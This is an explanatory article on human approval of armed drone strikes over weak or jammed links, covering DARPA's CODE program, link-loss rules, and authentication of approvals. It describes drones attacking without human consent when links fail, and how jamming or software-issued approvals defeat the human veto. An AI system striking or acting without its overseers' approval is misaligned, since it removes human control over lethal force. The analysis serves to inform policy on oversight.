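# Human approval of drone strikes over weak and jammed links

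## What does it mean to supervise armed drones over a thin link?

In supervisory control, one person sets the goals and makes the key decisions for a group of armed drones, which fly, search and coordinate among themselves. This places it between remote piloting and full autonomy. Some designs add a rule, here called deferral, that a drone that has found something to attack must hold fire until a person's approval of that target arrives by radio. The drone can send a small picture and receive a yes or no, so the exchange can pass over a thin link, meaning a radio connection that carries tens of kilobits per second or less. Live video needs far more.

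### Remote piloting

In remote piloting, people on the ground fly the aircraft and aim its sensors and weapons from moment to moment, guided by what its cameras show. This takes a lot of people. DARPA's *CODE*, the Pentagon research agency's summary of a finished program on collaborating drones, describes the usual staffing as a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator in continuous control, plus numerous analysts who receive the aircraft's data.

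It also takes a link that can carry video down and steering commands up without a break. Compressed video sharp enough to aim by needs roughly a megabit per second or more. Delay matters too. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to get up and down again, so a pilot on another continent sees the picture late, and the aircraft responds to the pilot's commands after a further delay.

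In *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, Atherton calls remotely piloted vehicles "an anomaly of open skies". American crews in Nevada could fly drones on the other side of the world because no hostile aircraft hunted the drones and nobody interfered with their radio. Without those conditions, cheaper sensors do not help, because the bottleneck is sending data back, not collecting it. Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Atherton that future battlefield communications would suffer from both congestion and "active and probably effective interference by the adversary".

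### What can be wrong with a link

Bandwidth here means the amount of data a link carries each second, not the width of the frequency band its signal occupies. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, told Atherton that CODE's developers had to work with no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre said that such a link could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object every other second. That allows about 12 kilobytes per picture if nothing else uses the link.

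A thin link may be steady, but it carries little data, which limits how much the supervising person sees. An intermittent link comes and goes because of hills, distance or interference, so requests and answers are delayed for an unpredictable time until it returns. A denied link carries nothing for as long as the denial lasts, so no requests or answers get through.

Jamming can cause all of these problems. A jammer transmits noise or false signals on the frequencies that a link uses, until the receiver can no longer pick out the message. The jamming has to reach the antenna receiving the message, which is the drone's when the operator sends an approval and the operator's when the drone sends a request.

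Jammers also attack satellite navigation. The magazine Outlook India pointed out in an October 2026 survey that some systems use onboard cameras and visual recognition to keep going when positioning signals fail. A drone can work out its position from the ground below, but it has no similar substitute for a person's decision.

### Full autonomy

Weapons at the other end of the range need no link after launch. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. "Engage" here means attack.

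Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who picks the target, not on who flies the aircraft or how clever the software is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Israeli Harpy as an early example, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself. Radars are easy targets for such a drone because they broadcast their own signature. A drone that navigates through heavy jamming without human guidance is not autonomous in this sense if a person still has to approve what it attacks.

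Jamming the control link does not affect a fully autonomous weapon, and this is a large part of its military appeal. The person who activates the weapon relies on a general description of its targets, without knowing which object it will attack or when. Nobody can correct the weapon if its software mistakes one vehicle for another or if civilians walk into the area after activation.

### Deferral in an example

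In a hypothetical mission, six drones search a wooded valley for a mobile missile launcher. Their one supervisor, eighty kilometers back, has drawn the search area on a map, marked a village as off limits and sent them out. The drones divide the valley among themselves, keep clear of one another and occasionally send back a line of text.

Twenty minutes in, software aboard one drone matches a long vehicle under the trees to its stored profile of the launcher. The vehicle is a pop-up target, meaning that no planner had picked it out before takeoff. A second drone views it from the other side. The first then transmits a target chip, a small image with the vehicle's position, the time, and the software's classification. The supervisor looks at the image, checks it against what she knows of friendly troops in the valley, and after half a minute sends approval for that one target. The drone receives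 it, confirms that it still has the same vehicle in view, and attacks. If she had thought the vehicle was a logging truck, she would have refused, and the search would have continued.

Under deferral, an approval counts only if it reaches the drone. If a jammer blocks the approval, the drone receives no message, just as it would if a refusal were lost or the supervisor were still deciding. The drone holds fire in all three cases.

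The US Department of Defense (DoD) classes a drone that defers to an operator as a semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The category also includes a cruise missile sent to a bunker that a planner chose last week. The missile needs no link because its target was chosen before launch, whereas the drone needs one because its target turns up afterward. The 2012 wording of the DoD's directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and attack targets that no authorized operator had previously selected.

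"Selected" is ambiguous, though. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the Pentagon's definition whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander's responsibility if they hit the wrong target is also unclear.

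International negotiators have drawn a stricter line. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description even if a person set the parameters of its targets. The chair of a UN session in September 2026 explained that a system still counts as autonomous if a person specifies a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to attack. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the version governments accepted that month also covers several weapons working together, so dividing the tasks among a team of drones does not exempt them.

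The September text is non-binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a review conference in November gave the experts two more years but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Whether operators choose an area or a specific target has practical consequences. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's account of a New York Times investigation, operators had directed the drone toward the station, and its onboard software then selected what to hit there, apparently the propane tanks. The finding is based on wreckage and on information from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. Under deferral, a person would have had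 to approve the tanks as the target while viewing an image of the place.

### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the public debate uses another pair of terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop." When a person is in the loop, the weapon can't attack a target until that person approves it, as in deferral. A weapon with a person on the loop proceeds unless the person supervising it intervenes. The Pentagon calls the second kind an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it counts as autonomous because it can select and attack targets without further input.

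While the link works, the two can look much the same from the operator's chair. Once it fails they do opposite things. A person in the loop who loses contact has prevented the attack, whether or not she wanted to. A person on the loop who loses contact can no longer prevent it. Jamming therefore shields the target in the first arrangement and in the second removes the human veto. (A designer can add a rule that an on-the-loop weapon must stop when contact is lost, but it then depends on the link much as deferral does.)

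The same drone can be used with a person in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call on each target. The person is kept in the loop here by a decision about how to use the drone, and the people who made that decision can change it.

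These widely used terms are not agreed legal categories. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive's 2023 revision, pointed out that American policy did not require a human in the loop, as many believed, and did not contain the phrase. The phrase has since appeared in targeting doctrine. An April 2026 revision, which Bloomberg reviewed for an article NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones where a human initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI would initiate them and humans would monitor. Deferral fits neither description well, because the drone's software finds the target and starts the exchange, but only the person's consent starts the attack.

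Human approval also doesn't guarantee good judgment. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, warns that an operator may formally decide to strike without being meaningfully engaged in the operation, or may accept the machine's recommendation without examining it critically.

### Two reasons that pull apart

Designers want this arrangement for two reasons, both given by DARPA. The first is to use fewer operators. Continuous control severely limits how far drone operations can grow, and the agency hoped to replace several operators per aircraft with one commander for all the vehicles in a mission. The second is to keep working under jamming, since a drone that flies itself and sends only short messages can operate where remote piloting fails.

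Coping with a shortage of operators and coping with jamming call for much the same software, but they make different demands on the link and on the person. If operators were scarce but there was no jamming, the link could stay high-bandwidth, and a supervisor with twenty drones could open full video from any of them whenever a request looked doubtful. Under jamming alone, each drone could still have its own operator, who would know its patch of ground and have nothing else to attend to. A force that tries to solve both problems gives one person requests from many drones and less information to judge each request.

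An intermittent link adds to the strain. Requests that build up during ten minutes of jamming all reach the supervisor when contact returns, just when her knowledge of the valley is most out of date. Verbruggen notes that supervisory control is less tiring than direct control and lets one person handle more systems, but it also causes boredom and lapses of attention, and an operator who has to take closer control in an emergency needs time to find out what is going on. Because the supervisor makes every decision, a jammer that cuts her off stops every attack by the group, not just one aircraft as it would by cutting off a single pilot.

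Verbruggen distinguishes centralized swarms, in which a leader or central planner assigns tasks, from decentralized ones, in which the vehicles reach decisions jointly or simply respond to their neighbors. Decentralized swarms suit a jammed battlefield because they need less bandwidth and have no single point of failure. They are also less predictable, because each vehicle acts on local information, so a supervisor who gets only a few short messages would be better off with a centralized swarm.

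Once a drone can find, recognize and follow a launcher without help, human approval may be the last step of the attack that still needs the radio. The approval may need only a few hundred bytes, but an enemy can jam even those. Unlike bad weather, jamming can be timed, and the enemy gains most by jamming when a drone is over the launcher and requesting approval. If the enemy knows that the drones won't fire without a reply, it can protect the launcher by blocking the link. The drones' owner can accept the lost targets or pay for links that are harder to jam, but will always be tempted to relax the rule. The main question about the design is therefore whether deferring a strike until approval arrives can still work against an enemy who deliberately attacks the link.

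## What did DARPA's CODE program build, and did its drones wait for approval?

From 2014 to 2019, DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program funded software that would let a team of drones hunt moving targets under one commander while an enemy jammed their radio. The software could send each strike to the commander for approval, as one DARPA video shows. Another video appears to show a team attacking without requesting it. After testing the software in the Arizona desert with communications cut, DARPA reported simulated attacks on pop-up targets but did not say whether anyone had approved them.

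### From the plan to the first flights

DARPA invited bids in April 2014. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) describes a plan with three phases. In the first, budgeted at $14.3 million, companies would analyze the task and design the software. In the second, at $15 million, they would start flying it. In the third, at $25 million, they would demonstrate a whole mission in three series of flight tests, finishing at the end of 2018. DARPA was funding research into software that the armed forces could load onto aircraft they already owned, not a weapon that a squadron could order.

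The plan named four areas of research. The first two were drones' ability to act on their own, individually and as a team. The third was an interface that would let a commander follow several drones at once and change their goals. The fourth was a software architecture to help commanders keep control despite jamming, poor communications and bad weather.

DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, a notice to industry from early 2015, listed what the agency saw as flaws in America's existing aircraft. Missiles could not adapt when a situation changed. Drones could, but only because large crews steered them. Aircraft near the enemy worked in isolation and relied on distant systems for navigation, targeting data and communication. The notice counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft, which matters for any rule that such aircraft wait for human approval before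 striking. If no answer comes, a drone can fly home with its weapon, but a cruise missile that waits until its fuel runs out is lost, along with the chance to hit the target.

Lockheed Martin and Raytheon won Phase 2 contracts to build and fly competing versions of the system. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) also names six other companies, including SRI International and Soar Technology, that had developed supporting technologies in Phase 1 and would work with Lockheed and Raytheon in Phase 2. Air & Space Forces Magazine put Lockheed's Phase 2 award at $7.4 million, about half of what DARPA had planned to spend on the whole phase.

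Both teams flew their software on RQ-23 Tigershark drones at a Navy range at China Lake, California. The software could control a drone's direction, altitude, speed and sensors. In DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), program manager Jean-Charles Ledé said the flights had exceeded their objectives for setting up the infrastructure and had shown "promising progress" toward collaboration. The flights tested the basic software and the test equipment more than the drones' ability to hunt together. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the work in Phase 3.

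### One commander's screen

By mid-2016 the two teams had selected about 20 autonomous behaviors. Ledé expected these to let older drones fly complex missions while an enemy interfered with their communications and navigation. DARPA did not list the behaviors when it announced the contracts, and it planned to build only some of them into the Phase 2 software.

The notice to industry gives examples of what the drones were meant to do. A drone with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a less capable drone toward it. Several drones could identify an object better by viewing it from different angles with different kinds of sensors. They could also relay important messages, help a drone that had lost track of its position, or attack in large enough numbers to overwhelm the defenses.

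According to Scharre in *Army of None*, DARPA's graphics showed relay drones connecting the team to a crewed aircraft that stayed back from the edge of the fighting. The person approving a strike might therefore be in that aircraft, receiving requests through the relay drones.

Viewing a target from several angles could strengthen or weaken human approval. The commander would have a more reliable identification to judge. But target-recognition software had never been reliable enough to be trusted to attack on its own, and Scharre points out that combining the drones' views might make up for that weakness. If it did, the Pentagon would have to decide whether to let the drones attack without her approval.

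DARPA's prototype interface let one person direct the team of drones by drawing and speaking. In the agency's example, a commander circles some of the drones on her display and says "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software forms the group, divides the search among its members and reassigns their previous tasks to the other drones. It also shows her how the new plan would affect the rest of the mission.

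The supervisor's main job was to judge what the drones proposed. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes drones that continually assess themselves and their surroundings and send recommendations to the supervisor, who can approve them, reject them or tell the team to collect more data. The third option is valuable on a low-bandwidth link because a supervisor who can't tell a launcher from a truck in a small picture can ask for another look. However, the second exchange takes time, and the link may drop. DARPA hoped that one person could command six or more vehicles in this way.

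CODE's technical specifications limited communication back to the commander to 50 kilobits per second, which assumes a slow link that still works. When jamming stops the link altogether, the drones' behavior depends on what their programmers and commander decided beforehand.

### Two videos, two kinds of control

Scharre describes a video DARPA released in May 2016 that shows the interface. An operator commands four groups of two to four aircraft each, named Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco. The operator draws a box on the map and sends Disco Group to search for and destroy all the antiaircraft artillery inside it. The aircraft fly into the box and begin to report what they have found.

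The operator then makes two separate decisions. First, the aircraft send suspected targets with suggested classifications, and he clicks to confirm that one is a Scud, a type of ballistic missile, and another is an antiaircraft gun. Confirming a target does not authorize a strike. A few seconds later, the interface beeps because Disco Group has drawn up a strike plan that requires his decision. The software gives a 90 percent probability that the target is an SA-12, a surface-to-air missile system, and supplies a photograph. When the operator opens the plan, a diagram shows the damage the strike could do around the target. A hospital is just outside the predicted damage area. He clicks "Yes" to approve the plan.

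The decision is split in two so that a correct identification doesn't become permission to fire, as it could with a single button. Whether an object is a missile system can be judged from the picture, but whether to attack it depends on what stands beside it, what the strike would destroy and what the commander knows that the drones don't. The video also shows why a general order can't replace the second decision. The operator had ordered strikes on antiaircraft artillery, but the drones proposed to attack a missile system, which he may have wanted but had not literally asked for.

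This demonstration shows deferral working as a designer would want, but with the interface operating under favorable conditions. The link works, and the software shows one strike plan to one attentive person, who answers within seconds.

The other video shows two teams of aircraft flying to attack a surface-to-air missile that a person has already selected. They fly around unexpected threats and share sensor data. When a "critical pop-up target" appears, Team A turns to attack it while Team B continues to the original target. The video does not show anyone giving permission. Scharre concludes that the commander is in the loop for the original target and on the loop for the pop-up target.

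He is probably right about what the film depicts, but it is weaker evidence than the interface video. An animation made to explain teamwork can leave out a mouse click to simplify the story. According to the video, the change of plan happens under the commander's supervision. Still, DARPA was willing to publish a depiction of its program in which drones turned on a new target with no approval step shown, so the agency is unlikely to have considered that step a fixed requirement of the design.

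### Approval as a setting

DARPA's instructions to developers do not settle whether the drones had to wait for approval. Developers were to provide a "targeting chipset," meaning a set of target chips and not a piece of electronics, so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre led the group that drafted it when he was a Pentagon official. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, but it holds them to the same standard of judgment and sets out how developers can seek approval to build and field them. A contractor could therefore meet DARPA's requirement with an interface that required the commander to approve each target, and perhaps also with one that showed her the targets and let her intervene.

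DARPA's summary of the program also leaves unclear whether a person must approve each strike. In it, drones recommend team actions, and a supervisor approves or disapproves them. According to the next sentence, the drones find targets and engage them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement." Rules of engagement are the orders that tell a force when and against what it may use its weapons. They might require a person's consent to each strike, or they might permit attacks on anything of a certain type inside a certain area.

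DARPA's 2016 announcement explains how the same software could serve both. After the software works out a new plan, it either carries the plan out directly or waits for the commander's approval, depending on rules set before the mission. DARPA's example is a search, which doesn't prove that strikes worked the same way, but the two videos are what one would expect if they did.

Stuart Russell, a leading artificial intelligence researcher who wants a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, told Scharre that projects like CODE concerned him because they seemed to show that the United States expected to be in a position to deploy such weapons later. Scharre raised this concern with Bradford Tousley, who directed the DARPA office that ran CODE.

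Tousley first said, "That final decision is with humans, period," by which he meant control of the mission, not necessarily consent to every target. When Scharre asked whether someone would have to authorize each target, Tousley replied, "I think that will be a rule of engagement-dependent decision." He said the rules might be more relaxed in a very intense war against an equal opponent, and the force would rely on the autonomy it had built in. He still wanted "some low data rate" to keep a person involved, and he expected gaps in the jamming to make this possible.

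Scharre came to think that Tousley wasn't dodging the question. Tousley saw CODE as the next step in a decades-long trend toward more automated weapons. He thought DARPA's job was to show what the technology could do, and that commanders and policymakers would decide how much of it to use. That division of labor is sensible in one respect, since engineers shouldn't settle the rules of a future war. But Russell's worry stands, because an agency that makes it possible to attack without approval has removed the main technical obstacle to doing so, even if it leaves the choice to others.

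Tousley expected the rules to loosen in a war against a strong opponent, which is also when jamming would be heaviest. Commanders would therefore be most likely to drop the approval requirement in the conditions that CODE was designed for.

DARPA built CODE so that a commander could require her approval for each strike, but it did not make that approval mandatory. Users could also change tactics easily. Ledé, who had moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory by 2019, said the software worked with something like a playbook, so users could create new tactics from one mission to the next. A force whose CODE drones waited for approval in peacetime could end that practice without buying new aircraft.

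### The tests at Yuma

In Phase 3, DARPA took the software to Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test range in Arizona, and flew real drones alongside simulated ones. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supplied simulated threats and effects. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series of ground and flight tests. DARPA (2019) reports the final demonstration in February 2019.

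| | 2018 series | February 2019 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Real drones | Up to six | Six Tigersharks |
| Simulated drones | Up to 24 | Up to 14 |
| Amount of testing | Three weeks on the ground and in the air | Four runs |
| Interference | Communications and GPS denied for extended periods | Communications offline, GPS unavailable |
| Opposition | Simulated air defenses protecting pre-planned and pop-up targets | Virtual targets, threats and countermeasures |
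| Approvals requested, received or missed | No figures published | No figures published |

In 2018 the drones started out under the supervision of a commander, who gave them their objectives. When communications became poor or failed, they kept to the intent of the mission plan and continued "without live human direction." They navigated, searched, and located and engaged targets, which DARPA says included pop-up targets in scenarios without communications or GPS. The engagements were simulated, and neither announcement describes a drone releasing a real weapon.

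According to the 2019 announcement, CODE changed the drones' link-loss rule, which determines what a drone does when it can't reach its operator. An older drone that lost contact returned to its last programmed mission. Drones with CODE could share information and respond together to targets and threats that appeared after they lost contact. Scott Wierzbanowski, who had taken over as program manager, called teamwork in such conditions the most challenging aspect of the program.

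However, a team can "respond" to a new launcher by attacking it, following it until someone answers, or sending a drone with a better camera. Only an attack raises the question of approval. The 2018 announcement is more useful here because it says the drones engaged the targets.

Suppose a drone in that series found a pop-up target, such as a launcher, when nobody could reach the commander. A simulated attack could have followed in several ways. The commander might have given advance approval, before contact was lost, to attack any launcher in the area. The drones might have kept the launcher in view and asked about it when the link returned. A relay might have carried the request and the answer. Or the testers might have left approval out of the exercise because they were mainly interested in teamwork.

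The words "without live human direction" best fit the first and last of these, in which a drone would have made a simulated attack on an object that no person had looked at. DARPA's wording doesn't prove this happened, because a scenario without communications may still include minutes when the link works. But neither announcement describes a drone finding a target, failing to get an answer and holding fire. DARPA would have needed to report such an event to show that drones still wait for approval when their links are jammed.

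DARPA's description of success also favors drones that strike without waiting for approval. The agency reported that the Tigersharks carried out their mission objectives even when communications were offline. If an objective was to destroy a pop-up target, a team that waited for required approval would have failed it. A fair test of waiting would record how many targets the drones found while cut off, how many they held fire on, and how many of those got away before an operator answered.

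The slow test aircraft make the results harder to apply to a real mission. Each Tigershark had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, and the testers scaled the simulated threats to match. A commander might take half a minute to answer a request. In that time, an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, covers 7.5 kilometers, while one flying at a tenth of that speed covers 750 meters. If the testers shrank the distances in proportion, the commander had a realistic amount of time to decide, but the radio messages had less far to travel. If they did not, the commander had about ten times as long to decide before the drone reached its target. In either case, an exchange between drone and commander would have been easier at Yuma than on the missions DARPA had in mind.

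The announcements also do not describe an enemy who attacks the exchange itself. In 2016 DARPA planned to pit the team against an "active, unpredictable adversary" in Phase 3. At Yuma the test team switched on threats and countermeasures, and communications went down for long periods. DARPA does not report whether anyone transmitted a jamming signal, or whether the simulated enemy timed its interference for when a drone needed an answer.

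The tests do support the narrower claim that drones can keep flying, navigate without GPS, divide up the work and locate targets after losing contact with their commander, at least when the drones are slow and the opposition is simulated. Deferral depends on these abilities, because a drone without them has nothing to send for approval when the link returns. The aircraft shared information throughout, so the short links among them must have worked some of the time, and the failure was probably mostly in the longer link to the commander.

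The evidence that one person could run such a team is weaker. Wierzbanowski said CODE let one operator command several aircraft, but in 2019 a mission team sat in the operations center and tracked the aircraft. DARPA did not publish how many team members gave orders or how many decisions each had to make.

Tousley had told Scharre that testing was his biggest worry about autonomous systems. He wanted tests that could quantify how far a commander could trust the drones, and he feared that the technology was advancing faster than the ability to test it. He also accepted that a swarm able to carry out a mission could carry it out against the wrong target. The two public announcements contain no figures for errors, refusals or missed approvals, so they do little to settle that worry.

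### The software after 2019

DARPA ended its part in the program in 2019 and handed the software to Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and buys the Navy's aircraft. The command took full ownership later that year, according to The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission Using An AI*. Because the government owned CODE, the Navy could share it. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at one of the command's research centers, said the Army or any other part of the Defense Department could have the software and a ready-made environment for developing it further.

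On October 28, 2020, the drone maker General Atomics flew an Avenger jet with CODE in control for more than two hours. The Avenger is much closer than the Tigershark to the aircraft DARPA had in mind. In *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020), the company says that an operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer and that the software coordinated the Avenger and five simulated aircraft in a search for other aircraft. General Atomics itself had added the air-to-air search behaviors. The drones only had to search, so the flight did not test an approval rule.

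DARPA had commissioned CODE to run a team of strike aircraft, but by 2022 the software had a smaller role. General Atomics' *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022) describes a flight of close to 30 minutes in which an AI pilot, trained by trial and error, chased and avoided other aircraft. The company used CODE to help pass data between that pilot and an infrared sensor. It used CODE for much the same purpose in the flight described in its *GA-ASI Flies Autonomous Collaboration Using Avenger UAS*.

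CODE's later history is hard to trace. In January 2026 an Avenger engaged a crewed aircraft in a live test, using what General Atomics' *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept in Company-Funded Demo with MQ-20 Avenger* (2026) calls the latest "government reference autonomy software." The company does not say whether any of it came from CODE. Military Embedded Systems reports that Naval Air Systems Command has flown two jet-powered target drones with Shield AI's Hivemind. None of these accounts describes CODE being used in a weapon in service, or a commander using it to approve or refuse a strike. The most detailed public account of CODE's approval step is still the 2016 interface video, in which the link never fails.

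## How does a request for approval work, and what happens when no answer comes?

To request approval, a drone radios a description of one suspected target to a person, who replies to permit or forbid an attack on it. If no reply arrives, the drone follows its link-loss rule. Whether a person really approves each strike depends more on that rule than on anything on the operator's screen.

DARPA's 2016 video of the CODE interface shows only the operator's side of the exchange. In many current drone strikes, the approval passes between people on the ground rather than over the radio link to the drone, which carries video and steering commands. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian team as a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. When a drone defers to a human, the approval has to travel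 by radio, where an enemy can block, delay or try to imitate it.

### One exchange, step by step

In the earlier example, six drones search a valley for a missile launcher. The exchange starts when software compares what a camera or radar picks up with stored descriptions of targets and scores each match. Designers choose the score at which a match becomes a request. If they set it too low, the supervisor gets many pictures of logging trucks, but if they set it too high, the drones miss launchers hidden under nets.

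The drone must then track the vehicle. Tracking software links the object in one image to the object in the next and gives the series a number, which the approval will later refer to. If the vehicle passes behind a barn and a similar one comes out on the other side, the software may transfer the number to the wrong vehicle.

Next the drone crops a picture to make the target chip and adds the track number and a margin of error for the position. A wide crop shows what is near the vehicle but leaves fewer pixels for the vehicle itself. A 12-kilobyte chip takes two seconds to send on a link like CODE's and about 19 seconds at 5 kilobits per second.

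On an intermittent link, the image chip waits for a transmission window. A well-designed drone replaces the waiting image with a newer one, so that the supervisor doesn't receive a ten-minute-old view when contact returns. The drone may also deliberately stay silent for a while, because transmitting can reveal its position.

The supervisor can approve, refuse or ask for another look, as CODE's commander could. Her screen needs to show the age of the picture, since a picture that waited four minutes looks just like a fresh one. Her reply is much smaller than the request, and at a hundred bytes it takes less than a fiftieth of a second to send at 50 kilobits per second.

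When the reply arrives, the drone checks that the approval is genuine and still valid, and that the object in view is still the vehicle the supervisor approved. The last check is fairly simple if the drone has tracked the vehicle continuously. If it lost sight of the vehicle, it has to compare the old and new images, and the cautious course is to send a new request. Software makes this check in both cases, so the supervisor relies on the drone to attack the vehicle she chose and not a neighboring one. The drone then attacks, or it releases the target and resumes the search.

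### What a valid approval must contain

A bare "yes" would be dangerous because the drone could not tell who sent it, what it referred to, or when it was meant to apply.

Authentication lets the drone detect whether anyone has altered the supervisor's message. The supervisor's equipment combines the message with a secret key to produce a short tag, perhaps 16 bytes long, which the drone checks. If the message has been changed, the tag no longer matches. Encryption alone hides the message but does not give this protection. With some ciphers, an enemy who knows which bit stands for yes or no can flip it without being able to read the message.

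A forged approval would make the drone attack whatever its software had proposed. This would help the enemy most when the software was wrong, such as when it had mistaken a friendly supply truck for a launcher. A forged refusal would stop the drone from attacking a real launcher, and it would be harder to notice than jamming because the link would seem to work normally. Both approvals and refusals therefore need authentication.

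The approval must also identify one drone and one request. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine approval on Monday and retransmit it on Tuesday, when the same drone was looking at something else, and the tag would still be correct. If each request has a new number and the drone accepts each number only once, it will reject the recording.

Precise addressing matters more when an order goes through a relay, because more than one vehicle receives it. In an invented underwater battle in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, a watch officer sends a spoken order with an authorization code to one vehicle. That vehicle rebroadcasts it through the water to two others, and one of them acknowledges, arms its warhead and attacks. The order therefore has to specify which of the three vehicles may act and against what. The relay should also be able to pass on an approval but not create one, because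 otherwise an enemy who captured it could order strikes.

An enemy could realistically capture cheap drones that crash or run out of fuel in its territory. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Execs Say Navy UV Fleets Need Rapid, Secure Updating* reports on two executives at Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor, who argue that the Navy can't practically protect every unmanned vehicle with the National Security Agency's Type 1 encryption. They propose software on each vehicle that would deny access to its data after capture and flag attempts to reverse-engineer it to issue false commands. Their proposal mainly concerns software updates, which also matter here because an enemy who could install new software could remove the drone's need for approval instead of forging one. Giving every drone its own key would further limit the damage, since the key from a captured drone would not work on the rest.

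An approval also needs an expiry time. A genuine approval that arrives late may authorize an attack on a launcher that now stands beside a bus or among friendly soldiers. An enemy can cause such a delay by jamming a reply while recording it, then transmitting the recording later. The request number does not prevent this, because the drone has not yet used that number, but an expiry time lets the drone reject the late reply.

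Expiry also helps when the supervisor sends an approval and receives no acknowledgment. The drone may never have received the approval, or it may be on its way to attack and its acknowledgment was lost. If another drone's picture then shows children near the launcher, she will want to cancel, but the cancellation may not get through either. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Over a link that can lose any message, no number of acknowledgments can make both sides certain that they agree. But if the approval expires after two minutes, she knows that the drone will not start an attack based on it after that time.

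This works even if the two clocks show different times. The drone counts two minutes from when it sent the request, and she counts two minutes from when she received it. If the clocks run at about the same speed, her count ends after the drone's, so the approval has already lapsed by the time hers runs out. This is useful when an enemy is interfering with satellite signals, which many systems use to get the time.

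How long an approval should stay valid is a compromise. A short period wastes good approvals that are delayed on the way, and an enemy who can delay messages for a few minutes can make every approval useless. But the longer an approval stays valid, the more time the target has to move and the surroundings have to change.

Authentication also cannot prove that a person made the decision, because it identifies only the equipment that sent the message. CSIS expects that software coordinating whole fleets will soon select targets and order attacks without a person in the loop, and it wants the Pentagon to count such software as an autonomous weapon. A drone taking orders from that software could wait for approval every time, check the tag, and still attack a target that nobody had looked at, because the software's approval would pass the same check as a person's.

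### Five rules for silence

Suppose the jamming begins just after the drone has sent its request about the launcher. What it does next depends on its link-loss rule.

| Link-loss rule | What the drone does | Main cost | What it may attack while cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and keep watching | Circles and tracks the launcher | Fuel, and time within reach of air defenses | Nothing |
| Go where the link may return | Climbs, or flies toward the supervisor or a relay | May lose sight of the launcher | Nothing |
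| Fly home | Abandons the search | Loses the launcher, and perhaps the whole mission | Nothing |
| Attack only what a person has approved | Carries out earlier approvals that are still valid | Leaves new targets alone | Targets that a person approved individually |
| Attack under wider delegated authority | Attacks objects that fit a description given in advance | No person checks the individual target | Any object of the permitted class in the permitted area and period |

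The last column shows which rules preserve deferral. Under the first four, losing contact never adds to the list of objects the drone may attack. Under the fifth, an object that was off limits because nobody had approved it becomes a permitted target when the link fails. Nobody has judged that particular object, though a person still bears some responsibility because a commander approved its class in advance.

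The fourth rule also lets a drone attack while out of contact, but only a target that the supervisor has already approved. If the supervisor approved the launcher before the link failed, the drone can still attack it, but must leave alone a second launcher that drives out of the trees.

Each of the four cautious rules gives an enemy something to exploit. If the drones fly home when they lose the link, the enemy can turn back a raid by jamming alone. Drones that hold can run out of fuel over the launcher or be noticed by the air defenses that protect it. If the enemy knows that the drones always climb to recover the link, he can wait for them to appear above the ridge.

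The drones' owner adopts the fifth rule to defeat jamming, but it also lets the enemy choose when the drones stop asking for human approval. He might start jamming when the only vehicles in the area that fit the description are decoys, or when a column of refugees has mixed with his own trucks.

Designers can combine the rules in sequence. A drone might hold for ten minutes, climb to look for a signal, then fly home. This is probably more sensible than any single rule, but whether the drone defers to a human depends on the last step. If that step is an attack under delegated authority, jamming only delays the strike, and until then the drone behaves exactly like one that defers.

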